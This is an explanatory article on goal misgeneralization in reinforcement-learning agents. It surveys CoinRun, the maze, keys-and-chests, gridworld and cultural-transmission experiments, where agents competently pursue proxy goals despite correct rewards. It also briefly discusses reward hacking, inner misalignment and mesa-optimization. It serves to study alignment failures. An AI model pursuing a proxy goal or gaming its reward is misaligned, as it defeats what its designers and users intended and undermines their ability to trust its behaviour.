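# Goal misgeneralization in reinforcement-learning agents trained from scratch

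## What does it mean for an agent trained from scratch to learn the wrong goal?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which an AI agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the only reward is a coin at the far right end of every level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent until it reached the coin reliably, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

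The reward in this experiment was correct. The agent got ten points for the coin and nothing for anything else. The network still learned the wrong goal, and understanding why requires knowing how such an agent learns.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation (in CoinRun, a picture of part of the level) and chooses an action, such as a jump or a step to the right. The game then returns a new observation and a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that maps its observations to actions. Here the policy is a neural network, and learning adjusts its weights. An episode is one play of the game from start to finish, and in CoinRun it ends when the character dies, takes the coin or uses up 1,000 time steps.

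Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets this out formally, and with a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for a little less, the target is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where π is a policy and r_t the reward at step t. The symbol to watch is the expectation 𝔼. It is an average over the levels that training supplies, and it gives no weight to any others.

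The finished CoinRun agent does not receive reward. Reward is used during training to change the network's weights; afterwards, the network only takes in images and outputs actions. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, make the general point that once training is over, what a learned system does no longer depends on the objective that selected it. "The agent maximizes reward" therefore describes the training process, and may or may not accurately describe the agent that training produces.

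The agents of Langosco and colleagues have two parts, an actor and a critic, which share one image-processing network. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation, and training uses those estimates to judge whether an action did better or worse than expected. The training method is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between letting the current policy play and making several passes over that experience to strengthen the actions that did better than expected. Because very large updates tend to ruin a policy that already works, PPO also clips the training objective so that one batch of experience gives no incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction (often 20 percent).

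### Why Procgen exists

CoinRun's designers built it to study a different problem, agents that memorize their training levels. Researchers had commonly tested game-playing agents on the same levels they trained them on, which can't show whether an agent has learned a skill or memorized a string of moves. CoinRun's levels are procedurally generated, meaning that a program builds each one from a random number, varying the platforms, crates and obstacles, so there are always new levels to test on. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and then tested them on unseen ones. With fewer than 4,000 training levels, the agents did much worse on the new levels than on the old, and some of the gap remained even at 16,000.

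CoinRun then became the first of the sixteen games in Procgen, a benchmark that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) described in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. Every Procgen game shows the agent a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and offers the same 15 actions. In one experiment, the team trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but a test on randomly drawn levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

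So Procgen is very well suited to training robust skills. But although CoinRun's levels vary widely, the coin is always at the far right. This did not harm the benchmark, because its test levels come from the same generator as its training levels. However, even an unlimited supply of standard levels would provide no evidence of whether an agent is trying to reach the coin or the right-hand end of the level.

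### Two failures that look similar

A capability failure occurs when an agent's skills fail, as when a CoinRun agent walks into a saw or gets stuck on an unfamiliar level. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) produced a clear case in *Goal Misgeneralization* by turning an agent's view of a three-dimensional world upside down. The agent got stuck in one spot and did nothing coherent. In goal misgeneralization, the agent still behaves competently and coherently, and an observer who did not know the reward might see nothing wrong.

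Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous than a capability failure, since a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent one can only cause accidents. Shah and colleagues make the definition a little stricter by requiring that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new situation. If it is not, they count the case as a capability failure. The requirement seems easy to meet in CoinRun, since an agent that can cross a level should be able to touch a coin in it.

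Goal misgeneralization also differs from reward misspecification, in which the designers choose the wrong reward. Suppose the designers of CoinRun had rewarded the agent for distance travelled to the right, thinking that this would lead it to the coin. An agent that ran past a displaced coin would then score full marks, because it would be doing exactly what they had rewarded. Exploiting such a mistake is usually called specification gaming or reward hacking. In the real experiment, the same run past the coin earned nothing. The agent's score therefore distinguishes the two failures. With a misspecified reward, the agent scores well without doing what the designers wanted, whereas in goal misgeneralization it scores badly on a correct reward. How low the score must be is a matter of judgement, since, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, Langosco and colleagues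 never formally define low reward.

Shah and colleagues explain both failures by distinguishing what the designers want, the reward they write down, and the goal that the system's behaviour reveals. Misspecification, also called outer misalignment, is a gap between what the designers want and the reward they write. Goal misgeneralization, or inner misalignment, is a gap between that reward and the system's behaviour. Better reward design closes the first gap but may not narrow the second.

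### Why correct rewards do not settle the goal

A learning problem is underspecified when several different solutions fit the training data equally well. Shah and colleagues describe two settings of a network's weights, θ₁ and θ₂, that both perform well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. In CoinRun, a network with weights θ₁ might head for the coin, while one with weights θ₂ might head right. Both reach the coin on every training level and collect the same ten points, so the reward does not distinguish between them. Which one training produces depends on chance, such as the random initial weights, and on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to produce some solutions rather than others that fit equally well.

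Underspecification also occurs outside games. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) examined models for medical imaging, language, computer vision and health records. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed. These models did equally well on ordinary held-out data but performed differently on tests designed to probe particular weaknesses. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases in which the wrong solution scores better on the training data. A network for diagnosing skin cancer, for example, learned to rely on the ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink carried real information about the doctors' judgement, so a network that ignored it could have scored worse. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent that sought the coin would have scored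 just as well in training as the agent that learned the wrong goal.

Langosco and colleagues report that the wrong behaviour in each of their experiments was consistent across several random seeds. D'Amour and colleagues, by contrast, found that the seed alone could change the outcome. The consistency suggests that in these games, inductive bias determines which goal the agent learns more than chance does.

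An agent can also learn a wrong goal that earns slightly less reward in training than the intended one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers training in which levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one are rare. A policy with the wrong goal then loses so little reward on average that it is still approximately optimal by the standard measure, and ordinary training may leave it in place.

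Langosco and colleagues name two conditions necessary for goal misgeneralization. First, training must be varied enough to produce robust skills. An agent that has only memorized moves for a few levels will break down in a new level rather than competently pursue the wrong goal. Second, there must be a proxy, some other goal that correlates with the intended one in training but diverges from it in the new situation. Because the agent earned high reward in training, whatever goal it was pursuing must have correlated with reward there.

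These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. If training on CoinRun had produced the coin-seeking network, that network would also have learned from thousands of varied levels, in all of which moving right went together with reward. Both conditions would have held, yet nothing would have gone wrong. For the failure to occur, inductive bias must also favor the wrong goal.

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that these two conditions are also weak. Almost every realistic task calls for varied training, and complex environments are full of proxies. Their analogy is evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success but produced creatures who care more about food and love. If the two conditions were enough, nearly every skilled agent would misgeneralize somewhere. It is more useful to ask which solution a given network and training method will favour, but the answers so far are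 partial. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a predictive understanding of how these behaviours arise is still missing.

### What "from scratch" leaves out

An agent trained from scratch starts from random weights and learns from one task or one family of tasks. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, call this *tabula rasa* learning and contrast it with methods that reuse earlier datasets or policies. Training from scratch is the usual practice in research, but it is the exception among large systems. AlphaGo and OpenAI Five, for example, were not trained from scratch in the way that a CoinRun agent is. AlphaGo, the Go program, began by imitating records of human games. During the ten months of training for OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, engineers carried the learned network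 over from one version to the next to avoid starting again.

Training from scratch makes the CoinRun result easier to interpret. A pretrained language model has learned from a large body of human writing, which includes many characters with bad intentions. If fine-tuning on narrow bad data makes it behave badly in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment, researchers have to ask how much of that behaviour was already latent from the text. The CoinRun agent learned from no text, so its wrong goal of running right can only come from the levels, the reward, the network design and the training method. An experimenter can vary each of these and train again. One run took Langosco and colleagues about 30 hours on a single graphics processor.

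A second advantage is that the reward in such a game is a few lines of code, so anyone can check how much reward any behaviour would have received. This is harder to check when the reward comes from human ratings. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. They offer it only as a possible case of goal misgeneralization. OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training, so the raters may have preferred answers like this, in which case the model was doing what its training rewarded.

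CoinRun is a clear example but a narrow one, because the agent is trained in only one small world. Its failure proves that correct rewards can produce a wrong goal, but it doesn't show how often this happens in systems with much broader knowledge.

### The definition does not require an inner search

The word "goal" may suggest that the network stores a target and a procedure for working out how to reach it. Hubinger and colleagues considered such systems in 2019. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, they call this mesa-optimization, and the network's own objective is the mesa-objective. They distinguish this from the behavioural objective, which is what the system appears to be optimizing, judging by its behaviour.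 One could assign a trivial behavioural objective even to a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes a thought experiment that resembles the later CoinRun result. An agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may navigate skilfully to the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues presented this as a possible failure of a mesa-optimizer.

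The later definitions drop the assumption about the network's internal workings. Shah and colleagues require only that the model's behaviour fit a goal, and say explicitly that the model need not represent that goal internally or want to pursue it. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments neither demonstrate nor address mesa-optimization. Shah and colleagues treat mesa-optimization as one type of goal misgeneralization, while Langosco and colleagues hold that either can occur without the other. For example, a network might search internally for ways to achieve exactly the objective its designers intended.

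This means that a network that has learned only to press right and to jump when something is in the way could still count as pursuing the wrong goal. That makes the failure much easier to demonstrate, but it leaves open whether what the network has learned should be called a goal or a habit.

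## What did the agents do in CoinRun, the mazes and keys-and-chests?

The plans for these experiments date from 2019, when no experiment had clearly demonstrated the theory of learned goals. In *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, Evan Hubinger (2019), the first author of "Risks from Learned Optimization", proposed training an agent in a world where several simple objectives would explain the reward equally well, then testing it in worlds where those objectives call for different behaviour. He wanted to know which proxies agents tend to favour, and he thought a clear example would help show that the problem was real.

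Hubinger soon proposed a maze experiment to test the idea. The agent would train on small mazes with a green arrow always marking the end, then be tested on a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. It would fail in the relevant way if it skilfully navigated to the arrow instead of the end. A few days later, Matthew Barnett proposed a game of keys and chests, in which the agent earns reward only for opening chests and needs a key for each one. He planned to train the agent where keys are scarce and test it where they are plentiful. He compared this to the human appetite for calories, which evolved when food was scarce and persists now that it is not.

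Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, carried out versions of both proposals and added two experiments of their own, all built on Procgen games. They called the phenomenon an objective robustness failure. The 2022 conference paper by largely the same team renamed it goal misgeneralization and revised some of the tests. It also sorts the proxies into four kinds, one for each experiment:

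| Experiment | Training levels | Test levels | Kind of proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin at a random place | Direction: move right |
| Maze I | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese at a random place | Location: the upper right corner |
| Maze II | Yellow line at a random place | Yellow gem and red line, both at random places | Ambiguous appearance: colour or shape |
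| Keys-and-chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Instrumental step: collecting keys |

Hubinger had thought the network might need a special component that performs optimization. Koch and colleagues used an ordinary network with no such component and no memory of earlier frames. Unless they state otherwise, they trained each agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps.

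Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, who later repeated the first of these experiments, give a formal version of what such tests look for. Let R be the true reward and R′ some other reward. Let 𝓔 be the set of training levels and 𝓔′ the set of test levels, and write π^R for a policy that maximizes R. A learned policy π has misgeneralized if there is an R′ for which

$$\pi|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}}, \qquad \pi|_{\mathcal{E}'} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}'} \not\approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}'}.$$

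In CoinRun, R rewards getting the coin and R′ rewards reaching the right-hand end. To demonstrate the failure, an experiment has to show that on the test levels the agent does not behave like a maximizer of the true reward, and that it does behave like a maximizer of something else. A low score is good evidence of the first, but the second is harder to show, and the four experiments do not show it equally well.

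### CoinRun

The agent crossed the CoinRun test levels competently even though they were new to it, so their novelty can't explain why it ran past the coin. Koch and colleagues report that it sometimes ran into the coin by accident. In a conference talk, Langosco and colleagues distinguished this result from a capability failure in the same game, which they produced by changing the contrast of the agent's input image.

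An agent that was not pursuing coins would still collect some, because some coins lie directly in the path of anything that runs right. A raw count of missed coins is therefore weak evidence of what the agent is pursuing. Langosco and colleagues addressed this by adding an "invisible coin" baseline, in which the coin is still in the level and touching it still counts, but the agent's picture does not show it. The agent can collect coins in this condition only by luck.

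The trained agent missed only somewhat fewer visible coins than invisible ones, so seeing the coin seems to have a small influence on what the agent does. If the agent were really seeking the coin, the difference would be much larger.

The appendix to the 2022 paper supports this with maps of which pixels most affect the output of the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward. The wall at the end of the level appears to affect it more than the coin does, though Langosco and colleagues say that the coin might still matter somewhat. The maps are indirect evidence about the agent's behaviour because a different part of the network chooses its actions.

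In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the test could seem unfair. Koch and colleagues raise this objection and reply that being unable to tell the two goals apart is what makes the problem hard. Their reply doesn't settle how common the failure is when training contains some evidence to distinguish the goals, but the failure did become rarer when they placed the coin randomly in a small share of the training levels.

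### Two replications of the CoinRun result

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm, V-MPO, and many more training levels, about 100 million. They evaluated the agents on 1,000 episodes and averaged the results over ten random seeds. When the coin was in the middle of the level, agents trained on standard CoinRun still ran to the end and typically ignored the coin.

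An agent that receives only the current frame has no way to go back for a coin once the coin has left the screen. Their network also had a memory, but it did not do much better than the original agent, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation.

Shah and colleagues also made the coin invisible, and the agent's average reward barely changed. They conclude that the agent earns its reward by hitting the coin by chance on the way to the end. This result is slightly stronger than the 2022 paper's, in which seeing the coin made some difference. The two teams used different agents and different measures (average reward and the frequency of missed coins), so I would not read much into the discrepancy. Both results are evidence that the coin was not the agents' main goal.

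Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent for as long and on as many levels as the original team had, then ran a larger test, on 50,000 levels. The agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of them. Their paper promotes a proprietary method for fixing the failure, but this agent, an ordinary one trained for comparison, did not use it.

Armstrong and colleagues also wrote a very crude baseline agent, which switches at random between moving right, up and right, and down and right. It got the coin in 55.50 percent of levels. The trained agent succeeded in more than half of levels too, but a program with no goal beyond moving right and no skill at avoiding anything can match almost all of that apparent success.

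The remaining gap is 3.63 percentage points, which is much too large to be sampling noise over 50,000 levels, so the trained agent does collect more coins than the crude one. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the extra coins come from skill, because an agent that avoids monsters, lava and dead ends gets further and so passes more coins. Comparing the trained agent with their baseline can't test this, because the two differ in skill as well as in goal. The invisible-coin comparison is better suited, since it hides only the coin and leaves the agent's skills intact.

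To check their explanation, Armstrong and colleagues looked at what the agent did in individual levels. In one, it has reached the right-hand wall and keeps jumping against it, even though the coin is visible on the screen behind the agent and there is nothing else left to do. This is hard to reconcile with a search for the coin.

Armstrong and colleagues' figures differ considerably from those of the original experiment. They report that one of the original authors considered their scoring method reasonable and confirmed that the earlier work had used a different baseline. The 59 percent is therefore best compared with the 55.5 percent from the same study, not with rates from the other two.

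### Maze I: the cheese in the corner

In the standard version of the Procgen game Maze, the agent must find a piece of cheese placed at random. Koch and colleagues trained the agent on levels where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, then tested it in the standard game. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

Reaching the corner of an unfamiliar maze takes some skill. Kruskal's algorithm generates the mazes, connecting all the open squares so that there is exactly one route between any two of them, not counting detours. An agent that only moved right and up would soon hit a wall. To reach the corner, an agent must sometimes move away from it first.

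In 2021, Koch and colleagues classed both CoinRun and this maze as "action space proxies", because they saw both wrong goals as simple patterns of movement. That describes running right in CoinRun well. In the maze, however, the destination is simple, and the movements needed to reach it differ from level to level. The 2022 paper's distinction between a direction and a location therefore seems to me an improvement.

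The experiment also reverses Hubinger's design. In his maze, the designers want the agent to reach the end, and they worry that it will learn to seek the visible arrow instead. Here the intended goal is a visible object and the proxy is a place. An agent with the same preference for places over objects might well have passed Hubinger's test by going to the end and ignoring the arrow, but only because its preference happened to match what the designers wanted.

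This experiment provides weaker evidence than CoinRun. Koch and colleagues describe what the agent did and supply videos, and the behaviour is simple enough for a viewer to recognize. But they do not say how many mazes they tested or in what share of them the agent went to the corner.

### Maze II: colour against shape

In both CoinRun and Maze I, the agent could follow either an object or a position, and it followed the position. Koch and colleagues designed another maze experiment that removed position as a cue by placing the rewarded object at random in every training level, so the agent had to find it by its appearance. The test levels contain two objects, each sharing one feature with the training object.

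The two versions of the paper use different objects. In the 2021 version, the agent learned to find a yellow gem and then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It always went to the yellow star, except when it occasionally got stuck in a corner. In the 2022 version, the agent learned to find a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Langosco and colleagues report that it went to the yellow gem 89 percent of the time, in 102 trials.

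With that many trials, the sampling error is about six percentage points in either direction, so there is little doubt that the agent favoured the object of the right colour. The change of objects also suggests that colour mattered, because the agent passed over a gem in the earlier version and went to one in the later version. An attraction or aversion to gems could not explain both results, but a preference for yellow explains both.

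Whether this is a failure depends on whether the designers wanted the agent to pursue lines or yellow things, since it learned to pursue yellow things. The later version rewarded the agent for a yellow line, and neither of the test objects is one, so the training reward, though correct, does not settle which they wanted. I would therefore treat this experiment mainly as evidence about inductive bias. It shows that when two features of an object predict reward equally well, a network may come to rely on one of them quite consistently.

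### Keys-and-chests

In the other three experiments, the proxy fits the training reward perfectly or almost perfectly. Keys-and-chests is less artificial in this respect, because the agent could learn from its training that keys are worthless in themselves. It gets a reward for each chest it opens and none for picking up a key, and it does both throughout training.

Koch and colleagues adapted the keys-and-chests game from Heist, another Procgen maze game. When the agent touches a key, the key is added to its inventory. Touching a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up one key. Training levels have twice as many chests as keys, and test levels have twice as many keys as chests.

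A small example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a training level has 4 keys and 8 chests, and a test level has 8 keys and 4 chests. Each opened chest is worth one point, every trip to the next key or chest takes 10 time steps, and an episode lasts 100 steps. One rule an agent could follow is to fetch a key, open a chest with it, and repeat. Another is to collect every key in the level before going to the chests.

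| Level | Rule | Keys collected | Chests opened by step 100 | Step at which the last of these opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: 4 keys, 8 chests | One key, one chest | 4 | 4 | 80 |
| Training: 4 keys, 8 chests | All keys first | 4 | 4 | 80 |
| Test: 8 keys, 4 chests | One key, one chest | 4 | 4 | 80 |
| Test: 8 keys, 4 chests | All keys first | 8 | 2 | 100 |

In the training level, the number of keys limits the score. Each key left behind leaves one chest shut, so an agent that aims to collect every key does as well as one that aims to open chests. In the test level, the number of chests is the limit because four of the eight keys have nothing to open. An agent that collects all eight spends 40 steps on useless keys and runs out of time with two chests still closed.

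The discount factor, which Koch and colleagues set at 0.999, makes the two rules slightly unequal even in training. In the example, an agent following the first rule opens chests at steps 20, 40, 60 and 80 and earns a discounted total of about 3.81. An agent following the second opens them at steps 50, 60, 70 and 80 and earns about 3.75, which is 1.5 percent less. In principle training favours the first rule, but only weakly, and an agent that opens the chests it happens to pass on its way between keys would lose even less.

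The trained agent's behavior was less extreme than the second rule. In levels with many keys, Koch and colleagues saw it go out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. They describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

The game displays collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach these pictures while a chest remained unopened. This fits well with an attraction to keys, since the agent gains nothing by reaching for keys it already has. But the agent was also mistaken about what it could reach, so part of the lost reward may come from a lack of skill.

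The evidence here is mainly a description of behaviour. Barnett had suggested comparing the trained agent with two hand-written agents, one as good as possible at collecting keys and the other as good as possible at opening chests. This would have directly measured which one the trained agent resembles. The 2022 paper instead has an appendix graph of average reward over the course of training. Langosco and colleagues say that the reward is much lower in levels with many keys than in the training levels, but their text gives no figures for the difference.

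In the example above, both levels allow a maximum of four points, so a lower score in the test level reflects worse play. But if the real test levels contained fewer chests that any agent could open, even a perfect agent would score lower in them, and that would account for part of the gap in the graph.

If the levels did allow similar scores, however, a large gap would mean that the agent often left chests unopened. Without a time limit, an agent that collected every key before opening all four chests would lose only about 5 percent of its discounted reward in the example, so delay alone would not explain a much lower score. One would expect unopened chests from an agent that keeps pursuing keys, but not from one that merely collects keys and opens chests in an inefficient order.

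## Does the failure occur outside tests that move the reward?

Langosco and colleagues designed their CoinRun and maze tests to produce the failure, by separating the intended goal from a proxy that had always coincided with it in training. These tests are therefore poor evidence of how often the failure happens when nobody is trying to produce it.

They also leave open whether the failure depends on someone rearranging the rewarded objects after training. Shah and colleagues report three cases with agents trained from scratch in which nobody does this. In Monster Gridworld, the episode runs longer than it did in training. In Tree Gridworld, the agent changes its surroundings as it becomes more skilled. In the cultural transmission case, the agent gets an unreliable partner. Shah and colleagues designed both gridworlds to display the failure, so these cases show more ways it can arise but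 not that it is common. The cultural transmission agent came from a project on a different topic.

### An episode that outlasts training

Monster Gridworld is a game on a 14 by 14 grid, all of which the agent can see. It starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains one point for each apple and nothing for picking up a shield. It loses a point when a monster catches it, unless it is carrying a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. Running away works poorly because each monster has a 20 percent chance of moving twice on every turn. The best policy is therefore to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples once there are none.

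Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so in a short episode an agent that always prefers shields to apples does about as well as one that prefers them only when in danger. Later in a long episode, trained agents have often destroyed every monster. The 25-step agent then faces a situation it rarely encountered in training, a grid with apples and shields but no monsters.

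It went on collecting shields. Over the 200 steps it picked up more shields and fewer apples than the agent trained on 200-step episodes, while the 100-step agent behaved almost identically to the 200-step one. Once the monsters were gone, the agents trained on longer episodes picked up shields about as often as an agent that moved at random. Like the invisible coin in CoinRun, the random agent is a baseline, showing how many shields an agent picks up by chance.

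The 25-step agent collected fewer apples but more shields. Going to a shield takes much the same skill as going to an apple, so it is less likely that the agent was simply bad at finding apples. The result also draws on eight agents for each episode length. Shah and colleagues trained ten from different random seeds, discarded the best and the worst, and ran each of the others through 100 test episodes.

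However, the 25-step agent did not ignore apples. Its behaviour fell between the intended goal and a fixed preference for shields, and Shah and colleagues describe its learned goal as collecting both. Many different mixtures of apples and shields fit that description, so the agent's behaviour is weaker evidence of a definite wrong goal than that of an agent that runs past a coin to reach a wall.

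In another respect, this case is more worrying than CoinRun, where the agent had no way to tell from the standard training levels which goal was right. The 25-step agent ate some apples in training and got a point for each, but never got any reward for shields. It could have learned the right goal from these rewards, but an agent lost little within 25 steps by failing to do so.

### A forest that the agent cuts down

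Tree Gridworld has no separate test. The agent gets a point for each tree it chops down on a grid of 10 by 10 squares, which starts with ten trees. It learns continuously and nobody ever resets the game, so it has to live with whatever it has done to the forest. When fewer than ten trees are standing, the chance that a new one appears is

$$r = \max\!\left(r_{\min},\; r_{\max}\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log(1+n_{\max})}\right),$$

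where n is the number of trees standing, n_max is 10, r_max is 0.3 and r_min is one in a million. With nine trees standing, the chance works out at about 29 percent. With one tree it is about 9 percent, and with none it is one in a million. Since no agent can keep chopping trees faster than they grow back, a forest of nine trees can yield roughly three times as much reward in the long run as a forest kept down to one, and bare ground yields almost nothing. The best policy is to hold back when trees are scarce.

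To follow what the agent was learning, Shah and colleagues took its policy at various points in training and measured its "affinity" for trees. They ran the policy in separate episodes in which every felled tree grew back at once, and compared its score with the scores of a random policy and a greedy one. An affinity of 0 means that it chopped no more than the random policy, and an affinity of 1 means that it chopped as much as the greedy one. They repeated this for every number of trees from one to ten. The agent went through four stages:

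| Stage | What the policy does | What happens to the forest |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | Rarely chops anything | Usually ten trees |
| Growing skill | Chops well, even when only one to three trees are left | Reward rises to a peak, then most copies of the forest are bare and reward stays near zero for a long time |
| First restraint | Mostly leaves the last one to three trees alone | Trees and reward recover |
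| Sustainable cutting | Mostly leaves one to six trees alone, and chops readily at seven or more | Usually six to nine trees |

The agent trained on 256 copies of the forest at once, but if all of them were bare, a new tree would appear somewhere only about once in 3,900 steps. This helps explain why the recovery took so long. The measurements come from one run that Shah and colleagues picked at random, but they report the same pattern with other seeds.

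Until its reward peaked, the agent was so bad at chopping that getting better at it always increased its reward. Its experience was consistent with both a goal of chopping sustainably and a goal of chopping as fast as possible. Only a skilled agent could thin the forest enough for the two goals to require different behaviour, so the agent's own improvement created the situation in which it failed.

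Shah and colleagues fit this case into their definition by treating all of the agent's past experience as its training and the present moment as the test. This may seem like a stretch, since the agent lost reward because of its mistake and then corrected itself, as in ordinary trial-and-error learning. But it could do so only because the trees grew back. In other runs, Shah and colleagues set the minimum rate of regrowth to zero. The agent again cut down every tree, and this time none grew back, so it had no way to recover.

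### A partner that leads the wrong way

The cultural transmission agent comes from *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2022), which studied whether reinforcement learning can produce an agent that learns from others. The agent moves through a simulated three-dimensional world of bumpy ground, obstacles and coloured spheres. It must visit the spheres in an order that changes from task to task, and it isn't told the order. The first sphere it enters always earns a point. After that, it gains a point for entering a correct next sphere and loses a point for entering a wrong one.

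During training, a scripted bot that visits the spheres in the correct order often accompanies the agent. The agent earns nothing for staying near the bot, although an additional training objective makes its network predict where the bot is. It learns to follow the bot because following leads to points. Since the bot disappears for part of the time, the agent also learns to remember the route.

These skills carried over well to new situations. The agent could follow a replayed human player, and it could still do the task by following a bot whose movements were 50 percent noise, though it had never trained with a noisy bot. But it did not learn to check whether its partner was right. When the bot demonstrated a wrong route and then vanished halfway through the episode, the agent kept repeating that route. Bhoopchand and colleagues list this as a limitation and call it unsurprising, because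 every bot the agent had trained with was nearly perfect.

Shah and colleagues then paired the same agent with an "anti-expert", a bot that always goes to a wrong sphere next. In tests with five spheres and 100 random seeds, the agent kept following the bot and did far worse than a random policy. The agent observes its past reward, so it had the information to detect the problem.

The trained agent did worse than random because it was good at navigating. An agent that acts at random or does nothing seldom reaches a sphere, so it usually scores 0 or 1. The trained agent gets past the obstacles to one sphere after another and loses a point for each one after the first. If it followed the anti-expert to ten spheres, it would finish with 1 − 9 = −8 points. A more agile agent would reach more spheres in the same time and lose more points.

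In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) say they did not design this example. Bhoopchand and colleagues had set up the training to produce a good imitator, and one of them, Edward Hughes, alerted Shah and colleagues to the behaviour. Nobody chose the training conditions to hide the difference between following the bot and visiting the right spheres, although the anti-expert did have to be written. The case is good evidence that training with an unrelated purpose can leave an agent with a wrong goal, but not that the agent would often meet a partner that exposes it.

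This may also not be purely a failure of goals. Shah and colleagues' definition requires the agent to be capable of working out the right order without a reliable guide, but Bhoopchand and colleagues found that the agent could not solve the task when the bot was absent from the start. In a simpler experiment, with four spheres on flat ground, an agent eventually learned to find the order by trial and error and no longer needed the bot. But the team wanted an agent that learns from others, so in later experiments they made the tasks harder as the agent improved, which kept it dependent on the bot.

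Shah and colleagues use a loose test of capability, under which an agent counts as capable if a little extra training would bring the ability out. The final agent might pass this test. Even if it did not, an inability to find the order would not explain such a low score, because the agent could have avoided most of the losses by standing still.

### How often does it happen?

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of their examples reveal little about how likely the failure is, because they designed the examples to display it. They also keep a public list of examples and have invited other researchers to add to it. The list can show how varied the failures are, but not how often they occur, because it leaves out the agents that generalized correctly.

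One proposed way to measure how often goal misgeneralization occurs is to take features that stayed fixed throughout training, such as the coin's position in CoinRun or the bot's reliability, vary them at test time, and count the fraction that lead to the failure. As of October 2026, no study appears to have estimated this fraction.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* notes that Shah and colleagues give no formal threshold for a low score, so counting how often the failure occurs would not be simple. The count would also depend on how the agent was trained. In Monster Gridworld, the absence of monsters caused the failure in the agent trained on 25-step episodes but not in the one trained on 100-step episodes.

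Two recent studies are systematic but measure something else. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* covers more than 100 agents trained from scratch, each tested in 276 kinds of maze. Every maze contains two objects, and the study records which one the agent reaches first. This maps agents' preferences well, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training goes wrong, because every maze forces a choice that training left open.

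Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) came closest to the proposed measurement in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They altered Atari games by overwriting the game's memory as it ran, mostly in ways that made the games easier. In Freeway, for example, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped the cars. They tested several common types of agent on about 30 variations of 17 games, and every type scored significantly lower overall. In a closer comparison on 15 games, with one variation of each, even the most robust standard agent lost more than half of its performance on 10 games, while human players improved on 13.

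Blüml and colleagues picked variations on which most agents were already doing worse, though, so ten out of 15 is not a base rate. A drop in score also doesn't show which kind of failure caused it. In Pong, the opponent's paddle moves up and down with the ball, and agents learn to judge the ball's height from that paddle, so they do worse when the opponent stands still. They rely on the wrong cue but may still be trying to return the ball, which would make this a capability failure. In Kangaroo, agents concentrate on fighting enemies instead of rescuing the kangaroo's child. But the game awards points for punching enemies, so these agents may be doing what their reward encouraged.

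## Does such an agent have a goal, or only a habit?

The rule "hold right, and jump when something is in the way" would account for most of what the CoinRun agent does. It includes no destination, but anyone who knows it can predict the agent's next move. Adding that the agent "wants" to reach the right-hand end would not improve the prediction.

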